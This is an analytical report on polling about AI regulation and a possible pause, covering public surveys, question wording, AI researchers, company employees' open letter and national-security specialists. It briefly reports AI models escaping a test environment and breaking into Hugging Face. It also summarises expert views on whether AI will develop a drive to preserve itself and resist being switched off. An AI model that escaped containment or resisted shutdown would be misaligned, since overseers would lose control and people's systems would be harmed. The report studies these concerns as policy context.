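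We estimate that at most about 21% would choose the ban if all three approaches were on offer, because anyone who liked it best should have chosen it in both pairs. By the same reasoning, at most about 8% would choose no regulation. The figure for the ban is roughly in line with Quinnipiac's poll, where 30% chose to stop development when they could also choose to slow it down.

The 63% therefore mostly measures how much people dislike the idea of having no rules. The institute interprets it the same way, as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

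The description of "no regulation" also mentions no benefits. The three pairs in these central questions contain no arguments, although the institute's report describes the questions as presenting regulation with the counterargument attached. Lighter-touch options did better elsewhere in the survey, where they came with a reason. In one question, 19% chose helping American companies develop AI quickly over safety reviews. In another, 24% preferred standards led by companies after reading that companies understand the technology best.

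The survey used the same design for data centres. When the choice was between no new data centres in their community and a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose to keep data centres out and 21% to allow them. When the local data centre came with AI guardrails, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% to allow them.

This 19-point fall is less than half the fall for the ban on more powerful AI. The guardrails may not have addressed many people's complaints. They covered AI safety (including a rule against AI-designed bioweapons), transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs, whereas the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania notes that communities are concerned about energy costs and local impact.

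### Eight questions about federal oversight

Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the survey. It averaged 68% on the five forced-choice questions and 65% on the three that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, so the format evidently made little difference.

The eight questions described eight different policies, so the range that the AI Policy Institute presents as the effect of wording may partly reflect differences between the policies. The institute acknowledges that the size of the majority "depends on the question". The 78% is for guardrails against no regulation, while the 59% is for letting government experts test models for national-security risks before release. A person could want mandatory standards but not want federal officials handling unreleased models.

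Two of the questions are similar enough to compare, since both were about safety tests before release and gave arguments from supporters and opponents. Testing by government experts had 59% support, while a bill in Congress that would require companies to conduct the tests had 71%. Support for the bill was 7 points higher than support for government testing among Republicans and 16 points higher among Democrats. One likely explanation is that Democrats didn't want the Trump administration to do the testing. If so, much of the apparent wording effect is a reasonable response to a different proposal.

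### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Only 21% chose the legal ban over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed that companies should wait but didn't choose the ban. The two policies differ, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The agree/disagree format may also have raised the 82%, because some people agree with whatever statement they read.

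A 2023 Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 American adults gives an idea of how large this agreement bias is (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). One statement supported government regulation that slows AI development, and another opposed it. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% agreed with the supportive statement and 37% with the opposing one. The same people rated both statements, since Bullock and colleagues later averaged each respondent's two ratings into a single score.

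If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would add up to about 100%. They add up to 108%. Suppose that true support is s, and that agreement bias adds the same amount, a, to both figures:

s + a = 71

(100 − s) + a = 37

Adding the equations gives 100 + 2a = 108, so a is 4 and s is 67. By this estimate, agreement bias raised support for a slowdown from 67% to 71%. This is crude, because careless answers could also produce the overlap, and the bias may be stronger for some statements than others. Still, it suggests that support for a balanced version of the AI Policy Institute's statement about smarter-than-human AI would have been in the high 70s. Agreement bias therefore can't explain most of the gap between 82% and 21%.

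People also agree with some statements more than others. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely voters rated a long list of principles in February 2026, including seven on keeping humans in charge. Of the seven, they agreed least with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe, though 69% still agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Agreement with the other six ranged from 76% to 85%. The 69% is probably somewhat too high, but respondents were clearly less comfortable with a prohibition than with an off switch.

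### What happens when technology leaders endorse a pause

Verasight's pause question began with the words "Some experts have proposed", which could make the idea sound more respectable. The best test of such a cue is an experiment that YouGov ran on 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023. Each respondent randomly got one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

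- With no introduction, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it.
- With an introduction saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- With the same introduction and a reply from critics, who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

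YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. That is fair, but only about 333 people saw each version. By the earlier formula, the margin of error is 0.98 / √333, or 5.4 points, for each group and about 7.6 points for the difference between two groups. The 4-point gain from mentioning technology leaders could therefore be due to chance, or the real effect could be as large as 11 points. The experiment rules out an effect as large as the one the AI Policy Institute got by changing the alternative, but not a moderate one.

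Support varied more between polls that used the same wording. In YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 adults earlier that month, 69% supported a pause when the question mentioned the technology leaders. The follow-up got 61% with the same words, an 8-point drop that is larger than chance would usually produce. This time the question came after a series on nine possible causes of human extinction, and the open letter was less recent news. The Sentience Institute asked the question again between May and July and got 69%. Differences in timing, question order and respondents can evidently matter more than a sentence about who supports the idea.

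In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question. It mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% answering "don't know".

The neutral answer does not explain the lower support in Rethink Priorities' poll very well. In that poll 24% took no side, only 4 points more than the roughly 20% in YouGov's version with critics, while support was 9 points lower. Most of the people who chose the neutral answer would probably have said "not sure" without it. A neutral answer is quite different from the option of a slowdown beside a halt, which gives supporters of a halt another policy they like.

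Part of the gap between the two polls may come from differences in who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The Sentience Institute found that Prolific users saw less risk in AI than other Americans, even after adjusting for demographic differences. Since the polls didn't randomly assign people to one wording or the other, we can't say how much of the gap is due to wording.

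No pollster appears to have repeated YouGov's test on a pause question in 2025 or 2026. Newer experiments have tested other opinions about AI. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities showed half of one group a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. The other half saw a version that put these concerns ahead of more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the comparison, presumably because people who worried about both kinds of harm didn't want to rank them.

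Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans different messages about AI and the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation. Information unrelated to loss of control can therefore change opinion on AI policy, but a message to read is a stronger treatment than a phrase in a question.

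### "Until proven safe", and other conditions

Adding a condition to the question probably moves the answer more than adding an endorsement, because a condition changes the policy. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, more than half of the people who wanted to hold off on superhuman AI would accept it once companies had confirmed that it was safe. A permanent ban would therefore probably get far less support than a ban "until proven safe".

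Support for a "ban" differed widely between two polls from the same fortnight in June 2026. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 1,000 adults picked the policies they wanted from a list, and 17.7% picked "Ban the use of AI." A week later, 63% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose its temporary ban over no regulation. Verasight's ban had no end date and would have taken away AI that people already use. Verasight's list also included more popular policies, such as taxing AI companies to pay every American a dividend, which 39.9% picked. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

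Some respondents may not notice a condition. YouGov, which has tested different ways of presenting five proposed bans in a grid, warns that people may react to a familiar keyword and ignore important context printed above the grid. Someone who reads "ban" and skips "until more research" is answering a question about a permanent ban. No pollster seems to have asked about the same pause with and without a condition.

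### Which AI people have in mind

The definition of AI can also change what people are judging. In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on AI's benefits, while a Pew poll found far more of them concerned than excited. Ipsos had asked about products and services that use AI. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven examined why the two polls seemed to disagree. It repeated one of them with 500 adults and used AI-assisted interviews to find out what they were thinking of. It concluded that people were not judging the same "AI".

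Two older polls show how hard it is to predict the effect of a definition. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll three months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile. Yet 55% of Monmouth's respondents favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs, compared with 70% of Rethink Priorities' respondents on a very similar question, although we would expect people who imagined something hostile to be keener on regulation. The panels and dates were different, so the definition may not have caused these differences.

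The definition of AI in a question about a pause partly determines which policy respondents are judging. Verasight asked about AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", while the AI Policy Institute's ban would cover anything more powerful than what already exists. A company could release several new models without breaking Verasight's pause.

### Counting the people who aren't sure

Pollsters can also raise a percentage after the interviews by leaving out people who had no opinion. In Verasight's pause poll, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. Among those who took a side, support was 67 / (67 + 16), or 81%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the 81% can't tell that about one person in six was not sure.

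Pauketat and colleagues found 71% support for regulation that slows AI, but this figure excludes respondents who had no opinion, so it would be lower as a share of all respondents. Their figure of 69% support for a six-month pause includes everyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center keeps "don't know" and "not sure" answers in the total, so its percentages are lower than they would be if it dropped those answers.

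### Who paid for the question

Groups with a position on AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, paid for many of the polls that campaigners quote. The AI Policy Institute writes its own questions, and one of its poll releases, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, quotes an AI Policy Network executive as saying "that's why we need AI legislation now".

Polls on data centres show how a sponsor's interests can influence what it finds. The AI Policy Institute wants rules for AI, and it found that opposition falls when a data centre comes with such rules. Climate Power, a group that promotes clean energy, learned from Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) that voters are receptive to data centres powered by wind and solar. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, tested favourable information about data centres. After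 respondents learned that some newer facilities need very little water for cooling, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less. (That doesn't mean 37% changed sides, since people already in favour could say they were more so.)

All three findings may be true, since people who object to data centres will often object less when offered something they want. But each group tested the remedy it was already promoting, and none of these results shows that voters would choose that remedy over others.

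Groups that take a position on AI policy don't always find more support than other pollsters do when they ask similar questions. The table below compares some results from both, including a May 2026 Fox News poll of voters.

| Subject | Group with a position | Other pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing advanced AI | Future of Life Institute: 64% support a pause until there is proof of safety | Verasight: 67% favour a pause until regulations are stronger |
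| Safety requirements | AI Policy Institute: 71% support mandatory tests before release | Quinnipiac: 86% want independent standards even if they slow development |
| Data centres nearby | AI Policy Institute: 57% or 38% would keep them out, depending on the alternative | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 49% oppose new ones |
| Working with other countries | AI Policy Institute: 55% support shared standards, 26% oppose them | Fox News: 51% prefer to coordinate, 49% to act independently |

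The sponsors' figures are lower on pausing and on safety requirements, and Annenberg's 49% is about midway between the AI Policy Institute's two results. University surveys, such as the University of Maryland's in 2025, also find majorities for regulation after people have considered the case against it. Campaigners clearly did not invent the general preference for caution.

The polls differ more on international cooperation when unsure respondents are excluded. Without the 19% who weren't sure, the AI Policy Institute's poll shows 68% in favour, compared with 51% in Fox News's. Among Republicans who took a side, about 60% supported shared standards in the institute's poll, while about 60% preferred to act independently in Fox's. Sponsorship could explain this difference, but so could the answer options. Respondents who disliked the institute's proposal could only oppose it, whereas Fox offered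 an independent American policy, which many Republicans find attractive in itself. Fathom offered a similar choice to Fox's and also found the public almost evenly divided.

Some questions written for sponsors are harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's February survey asked people to choose between two long statements. One combined human control of AI with protection for children and families, privacy rights and holding companies accountable for harm. The other favoured moving fast, with few rules and narrow liability. The first won by 80% to 10%, but anyone who cared only about protecting children would have chosen it, so the result is weak evidence of support for controls on superintelligence. Respondents had already read five similar pairs, and they rated the prohibition afterwards.

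The AI Policy Institute defends its polling as neutrally ordered, balanced in framing and free of questions designed to push people towards a view. Many of its questions do include a fair argument against the policy. But one asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. Neither answer suited someone who considered the risk small but wanted Congress to look into it. The first pair involving the ban also comes after 16 other questions about AI, several of which mention cyberattacks or bioweapons.

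The order of the questions may have affected the answers less than we might expect. When YouGov reordered its questions in April 2023, partly to avoid alarming people before asking how worried they were, the share who were concerned that AI could end the human race was 46% with either order.

The institute also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, and reports that the results were very similar. This is good evidence that its opt-in panels don't produce strange answers, at least on those questions. But a leading question will usually get much the same result from any panel, so the similar results don't show whether the questions are fair.

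The AI Policy Institute's strongest defence is that it publishes its full wording and results, so readers can check its claims. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, one of its press releases, reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a local data centre with guardrails, but both options in that question allowed the data centre. When respondents could refuse it, 54% of Republicans chose the data centre with guardrails, while Democrats were tied, with 44% choosing it and 44% refusing.

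## What do AI researchers and AI company staff support?

AI researchers are more divided about slowing AI down than the public is. In the best survey on the subject, from 2023, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster. Since then, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked in a signed letter for the means to slow development, but nobody knows what share of their colleagues agree. No published survey of researchers appears to include a question about a verified pause or an international monitoring body.

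### Faster or slower?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its October 2023 survey, it looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

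In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. In total, 675 people answered a question about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | Approximate number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster | 105 | 15.6% |
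| Somewhat faster | 154 | 22.8% |
| The speed at the time | 182 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 202 | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 32 | 4.8% |

The two faster answers beat the two slower ones by 3.7 points. The margin of error on a gap between two groups of answers to the same question is

1.96 × √((0.384 + 0.347 − 0.037²) / 675) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points, so this is effectively a tie.

Respondents were also told to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". That makes the question closer to one about a coordinated slowdown than almost anything pollsters have asked the public. The assumption ruled out a rival company, or China, continuing at full speed, which inspectors would have to prevent in a real agreement. The 38% who wanted faster progress therefore wanted it for all projects, and fear of losing a race can't explain why only about a third wanted slower progress.

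The question still did not ask about policy, and a researcher could feel happier about slower AI progress without wanting governments to enforce it. It also did not include a halt among the possible answers. The closest option was "much slower", which fewer than one in twenty chose.

The meaning of "current speed" also changes over time. In 2023, 62% preferred the pace of that time or a slower one, and some of them may well think that AI now moves too fast. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by July 2026 an OpenAI employee was writing of AI "making frontier math breakthroughs". AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the *FAQ* on its methodology lists the results as "coming soon". The journal version of the 2023 paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys,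 so the newest published answers on speed seem to be three years old.

Many of these researchers were worried about AI but didn't want it to slow down. About 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Only 35% wanted slower progress, so at least 23% gave that outcome such a chance but didn't want progress to slow. Most respondents also thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and anyone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to want it soon. There was more agreement on safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

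### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the AI Impacts survey for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk and for treating researchers as forecasters by asking them to put probabilities on extinction. Their own survey, from University College London, asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024, without paying respondents, and analysed 4,260 responses.

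Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk and 4% named aligning and controlling AI, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

That may be right, but the 3% doesn't contradict the 58%. A researcher can think there is a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry most about the fake videos circulating today. The 3% also doesn't measure support for oversight, since someone who worries about criminals using AI has good reason to want an international monitoring body.

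The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with it. The AI Impacts invitation also avoided mentioning risk, which should have kept worried researchers from being especially likely to respond. Even respondents to its survey who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similar. The AI Impacts sample is probably more representative of people who publish at the top conferences, while the O'Donovan sample covers a wider field.

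The London survey helps explain why researchers are less keen than the public to slow down. Only 9% of the researchers surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of British adults in a 2023 government survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

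However, a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise, found that experts shared the public's wish for more regulation. In another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 77% put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence about the speed they favour, because respondents were unlikely to choose an unacceptable profile. It may matter more that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, since people who believe that have little reason to want an emergency halt.

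*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares researchers with the public more directly, but only on AI that could have experiences of its own. On whether governments should regulate such systems now, the public averaged 0.81 on a scale from −2 to +2, and about 250 AI researchers averaged −0.09. The researchers leaned against a ban (−0.91) and more firmly against never regulating (−1.17), but they wanted developers to put safeguards in place now (0.79). This preference for safeguards over bans resembles the preference for safety research over slower progress, though questions about conscious machines are a poor substitute for questions about a pause.

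### Outside auditors, but not rivals

In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. The results are in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

On average, 85% of respondents supported a given practice, and 98% (50 of 51) wanted outside organisations to audit companies' models. AI company staff agreed more strongly on average than academics did, even though their employers would have to comply.

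They were less supportive when the outsiders were competitors. On scrutiny of one laboratory by another, 15% disagreed and 18% answered "I don't know". The paper's other figures imply that between 55% and 67% agreed. Telling other laboratories in advance was the least popular practice, with 42% in favour, 13% against, 29% neutral and 16% who didn't know. This matters for the choice between a monitoring body and mutual inspection, because nearly all of these experts accept a neutral auditor but they are much less sure about letting rivals inspect each other. However, the questions concerned rival companies, not rival countries, and the 15% who disagreed with scrutiny by another laboratory were probably six people out of 39.

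The list also included an item on pausing. No more than 16% of respondents disagreed with any practice on the list, so pausing can't have been very unpopular. But the statements were about what companies should do as good practice, which is very different from several governments stopping the whole industry.

Schuett and colleagues chose the participants for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. People who work on a danger usually take it seriously, so this selection will have raised the level of agreement, as will the agree/disagree format. The results show what a community of specialists considered reasonable in 2023 and can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole.

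### What 1,300 signatures show

Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says the world may need "the option to buy time". Its only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

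The signatories ask for the means to slow AI development but leave open when to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the letter's text by presenting it as a call to slow down, and a reader who saw only that headline would think the signatories wanted an immediate slowdown.

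The number of signatories grew quickly. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made a copy of the list, which has 1,134 names. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

None of these numbers is a percentage, because a letter counts only the people who say yes. To turn 1,324 signatures into a level of support, we would need to know how many people could have signed, and even that depends on whom we count. If the companies had 10,000 researchers and engineers working on AI, the signatories would be 13% of them. If we counted everyone on the payroll and that came to 50,000, they would be under 3%. (Both totals are invented.)

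We would also need to know why everyone else didn't sign. Some will have disagreed, while others never saw the letter, were afraid for their careers or thought it too weak. A survey with a 15% response rate also leaves most people's views unknown, but it records the answers of people who disagree. Because the researchers know whom they invited, they can check whether those who replied resemble those who didn't, which nobody can do with a petition. AI Impacts found, for instance, that women were about a third less likely than average to take part in its survey.

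Pressure from employers could have raised or lowered the number of signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees take little risk by signing a letter their employer supports, and may feel expected to sign. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, kept their names off the public list, so some evidently saw a reason to be careful.

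The letter shows that supporters include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. A survey that counts every researcher equally would not reflect that these people have far more say than most over how fast their companies move.

The personal comments under the letter show that the signatories want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes well beyond the letter's request. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously that the statement helps people recognise a "possible need" for coordination, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. So some insiders want a coordinated slowdown now. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories at the time had left a comment,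 and people with strong views are the most likely to comment.

### What company leaders say, and on what condition

Company leaders have become much more willing to talk about slowing down. In 2023, Altman criticised the six-month pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023)). In January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. In July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with the White House. In September, a few days before most of the industry's chief executives endorsed a slowdown, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring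 well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

Pachocki objects to maximum speed, but his objection would still allow a company to build larger models more slowly. In the terms used in the first section, he is asking for a slowdown.

The leaders' support also depends on everyone else slowing down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it, and that companies want a neutral party to verify that they all follow the same rules. The same reasoning makes a verified slowdown attractive to countries.

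An AI company leader who supports a slowdown only if everyone joins can say so for years without giving anything up. Critics made this point about the open letters of 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites researchers who noted that some of the most prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. It also quotes one critic who called a 2023 statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference". Critics suspect that leading companies would benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position.

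Both explanations could be true of the same person, and public statements aren't enough to tell them apart. Actions are better evidence. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. The pause was only partial, though, and followed an embarrassing public failure.

Some of the companies' other commitments could also make a pause harder to verify. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the July letter came only days after the same laboratories had championed openness in a separate industry letter. That letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Willison noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed it. Somebody could consistently support both letters, but the more powerful downloadable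 models become, the harder it is for an inspector to be sure that nobody is still improving them.

### Who disagrees, and why

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for disagreement more closely than the other surveys, but it is small. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked when "we" should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

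Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while answers from people in industry varied more. Both groups were tiny, with only about ten safety researchers and 18 people in industry. The paper says that 36 industry professionals preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or six or seven people.

Field also found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts, who want AGI sooner, regard AI as a tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overdone. Others want to wait because they expect advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who would build AGI soon rated their agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs" at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build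 it. If an off switch will always work, a pause has drawbacks and hardly any benefits, so much of the dispute about pausing is about whether AI will be more like a tool or an agent.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the cause could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Field's experiment also gives his explanation little support. He randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and their opinions hardly changed. However, one short text is a weak test of what a longer education would do.

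In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both, so respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. Someone who holds both views would probably welcome audits and safety research but find a global halt excessive.

Other researchers agree that AI is dangerous but think advocates of a pause are focusing on the wrong danger. According to *Measuring the Machine*, virtually all critics of the 2023 letters complained that the letters neglected the harm AI already does. The worries in the London survey suggest that this view is common. A pause on new models would do nothing about misinformation from existing ones, so these researchers might oppose it as a distraction, or accept it and ask for other measures as well.

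Some also object because they fear other countries will get ahead. One of Field's respondents complained that America was copying European restrictions while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. This objection is strong against a unilateral pause and much weaker against a verified one, but none of these surveys asked researchers to compare the two. AI Impacts could easily test how much support for slower progress depends on everyone slowing down together. It could give half its respondents the question on speed without the sentence about all projects changing speed equally, then compare the two groups' answers.

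Finke proposes a survey of AI experts in the United States and China on which risks they see and which remedies they would trust. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey could reveal unsuspected agreement. Company staff would be worth surveying in the same way. Three hundred anonymous answers from a random sample would have a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points, and would be better evidence of how many insiders want a slowdown than another thousand signatures.

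## What do foreign-policy and national-security specialists support?

Most of the national-security specialists in a spring 2026 survey wanted arms-control agreements on AI weapons, but fewer than half thought international coordination was an effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe. In another survey that spring, more than 80% of foreign-policy experts expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. Neither survey's published results show how many specialists would support a verified pause or mutual inspection.

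The two surveys are easy to misread together because one was mostly about what specialists want and the other about what they expect. What they think could work is a separate question.

### Wanting an agreement and expecting one

Imagine a retired diplomat who would love to see American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's AI data centres. She thinks there is a 60% chance that inspectors could catch a hidden training run if both governments let them in, but only a 15% chance that both governments will agree to it by 2035. In her view, the chance of a working inspection regime by then is

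0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09,

or 9%. Suppose she values a working regime at +100 and any other outcome at −5, since failed talks waste time. Trying to get one is then worth

0.09 × 100 − 0.91 × 5 ≈ +4.5.

A specialist could, without contradicting herself, tell a pollster that her government should seek the agreement, that inspections are probably feasible, and that the regime is very unlikely to exist in 2035.

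A colleague with the same forecasts might worry more about a bad agreement, under which China cheats while Washington relaxes. If he values anything short of a working regime at −20, trying is worth 9 − 18.2, or about −9, and he would oppose it. He too would welcome inspections that worked. (All these numbers are invented.)

Real specialists disagree in much the same way. Stokes and Remler (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, want the United States to talk to China about military AI, and they see some benefit even if the talks fail. If China withdraws or grandstands, they write, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant". The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), by contrast, argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that AI regulation would probably hurt the United States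 more than China.

### What national-security professionals want

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions. All 111 people who completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview, were based in the United States. They included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

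The table gives the results closest to the proposals in the first section.

| Subject | Result | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the US should pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain; 14 people answered "other" | What they want |
| How arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems (42 respondents, who could choose several answers) | 72% confidence-building measures; 62% red lines or prohibitions; 59% using AI to help verify treaties; 26% informal norms alone | What they want |
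| The balance between speed and safety in AI development | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed | What they want |
| Which kind of AI to prioritise | 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous | What they want |
| Whether international coordination is effective against catastrophic AI risks | 44% had confidence in it, the lowest share for any approach | What they think works |
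| How AI will affect the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% increase, 7% reduce, 27% uncertain | What they expect |

The 61% is the clearest sign of support for an international agreement, but the question was about weapons. Such an agreement could ban autonomous drones without restricting AI laboratories. The strongest consensus in the survey, at 96%, was that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Both results concern limits on how militaries use AI, whereas a pause would limit what companies can build. The 59% support for verification refers to using AI to help check nuclear treaties, not to having inspectors check AI.

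At least 17% of respondents must have wanted arms control without having much confidence in international coordination. Some may have doubted that countries would comply, like several of the people who answered "other". Most of those 14 gave conditional support, and some questioned whether anyone could design or enforce such agreements. But "international coordination" could mean anything from an annual conference to an agency with inspectors, and the ratings were spread across the whole scale. Respondents had much more confidence in testing and evaluating models, at 79%. (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also give 74% for testing, probably because one of the figures leaves out people who were unsure.)

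Respondents who favoured caution outnumbered those who favoured speed by 3 points, or about three of the 111 people surveyed. The survey's foreword describes this balance as already tilted towards caution, but even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap would be more than 14 points. American voters were far more cautious in the *Trump and AI* poll, though they had no "balanced" option.

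About 66% of respondents were concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, and more than a third were "extremely concerned", yet no one gave that top rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list. That is hard to believe in a sample of about a hundred people, and there may have been a problem with the scale. The ranking of the risks therefore deserves less weight than the support for arms control.

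Many written answers discussed whether the American government can check what AI companies tell it. Respondents complained that it can't independently test advanced systems, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this as one of the survey's key findings. This matters for verification because a government that can't check domestic companies' claims would struggle to interpret what its inspectors saw in a Chinese data centre.

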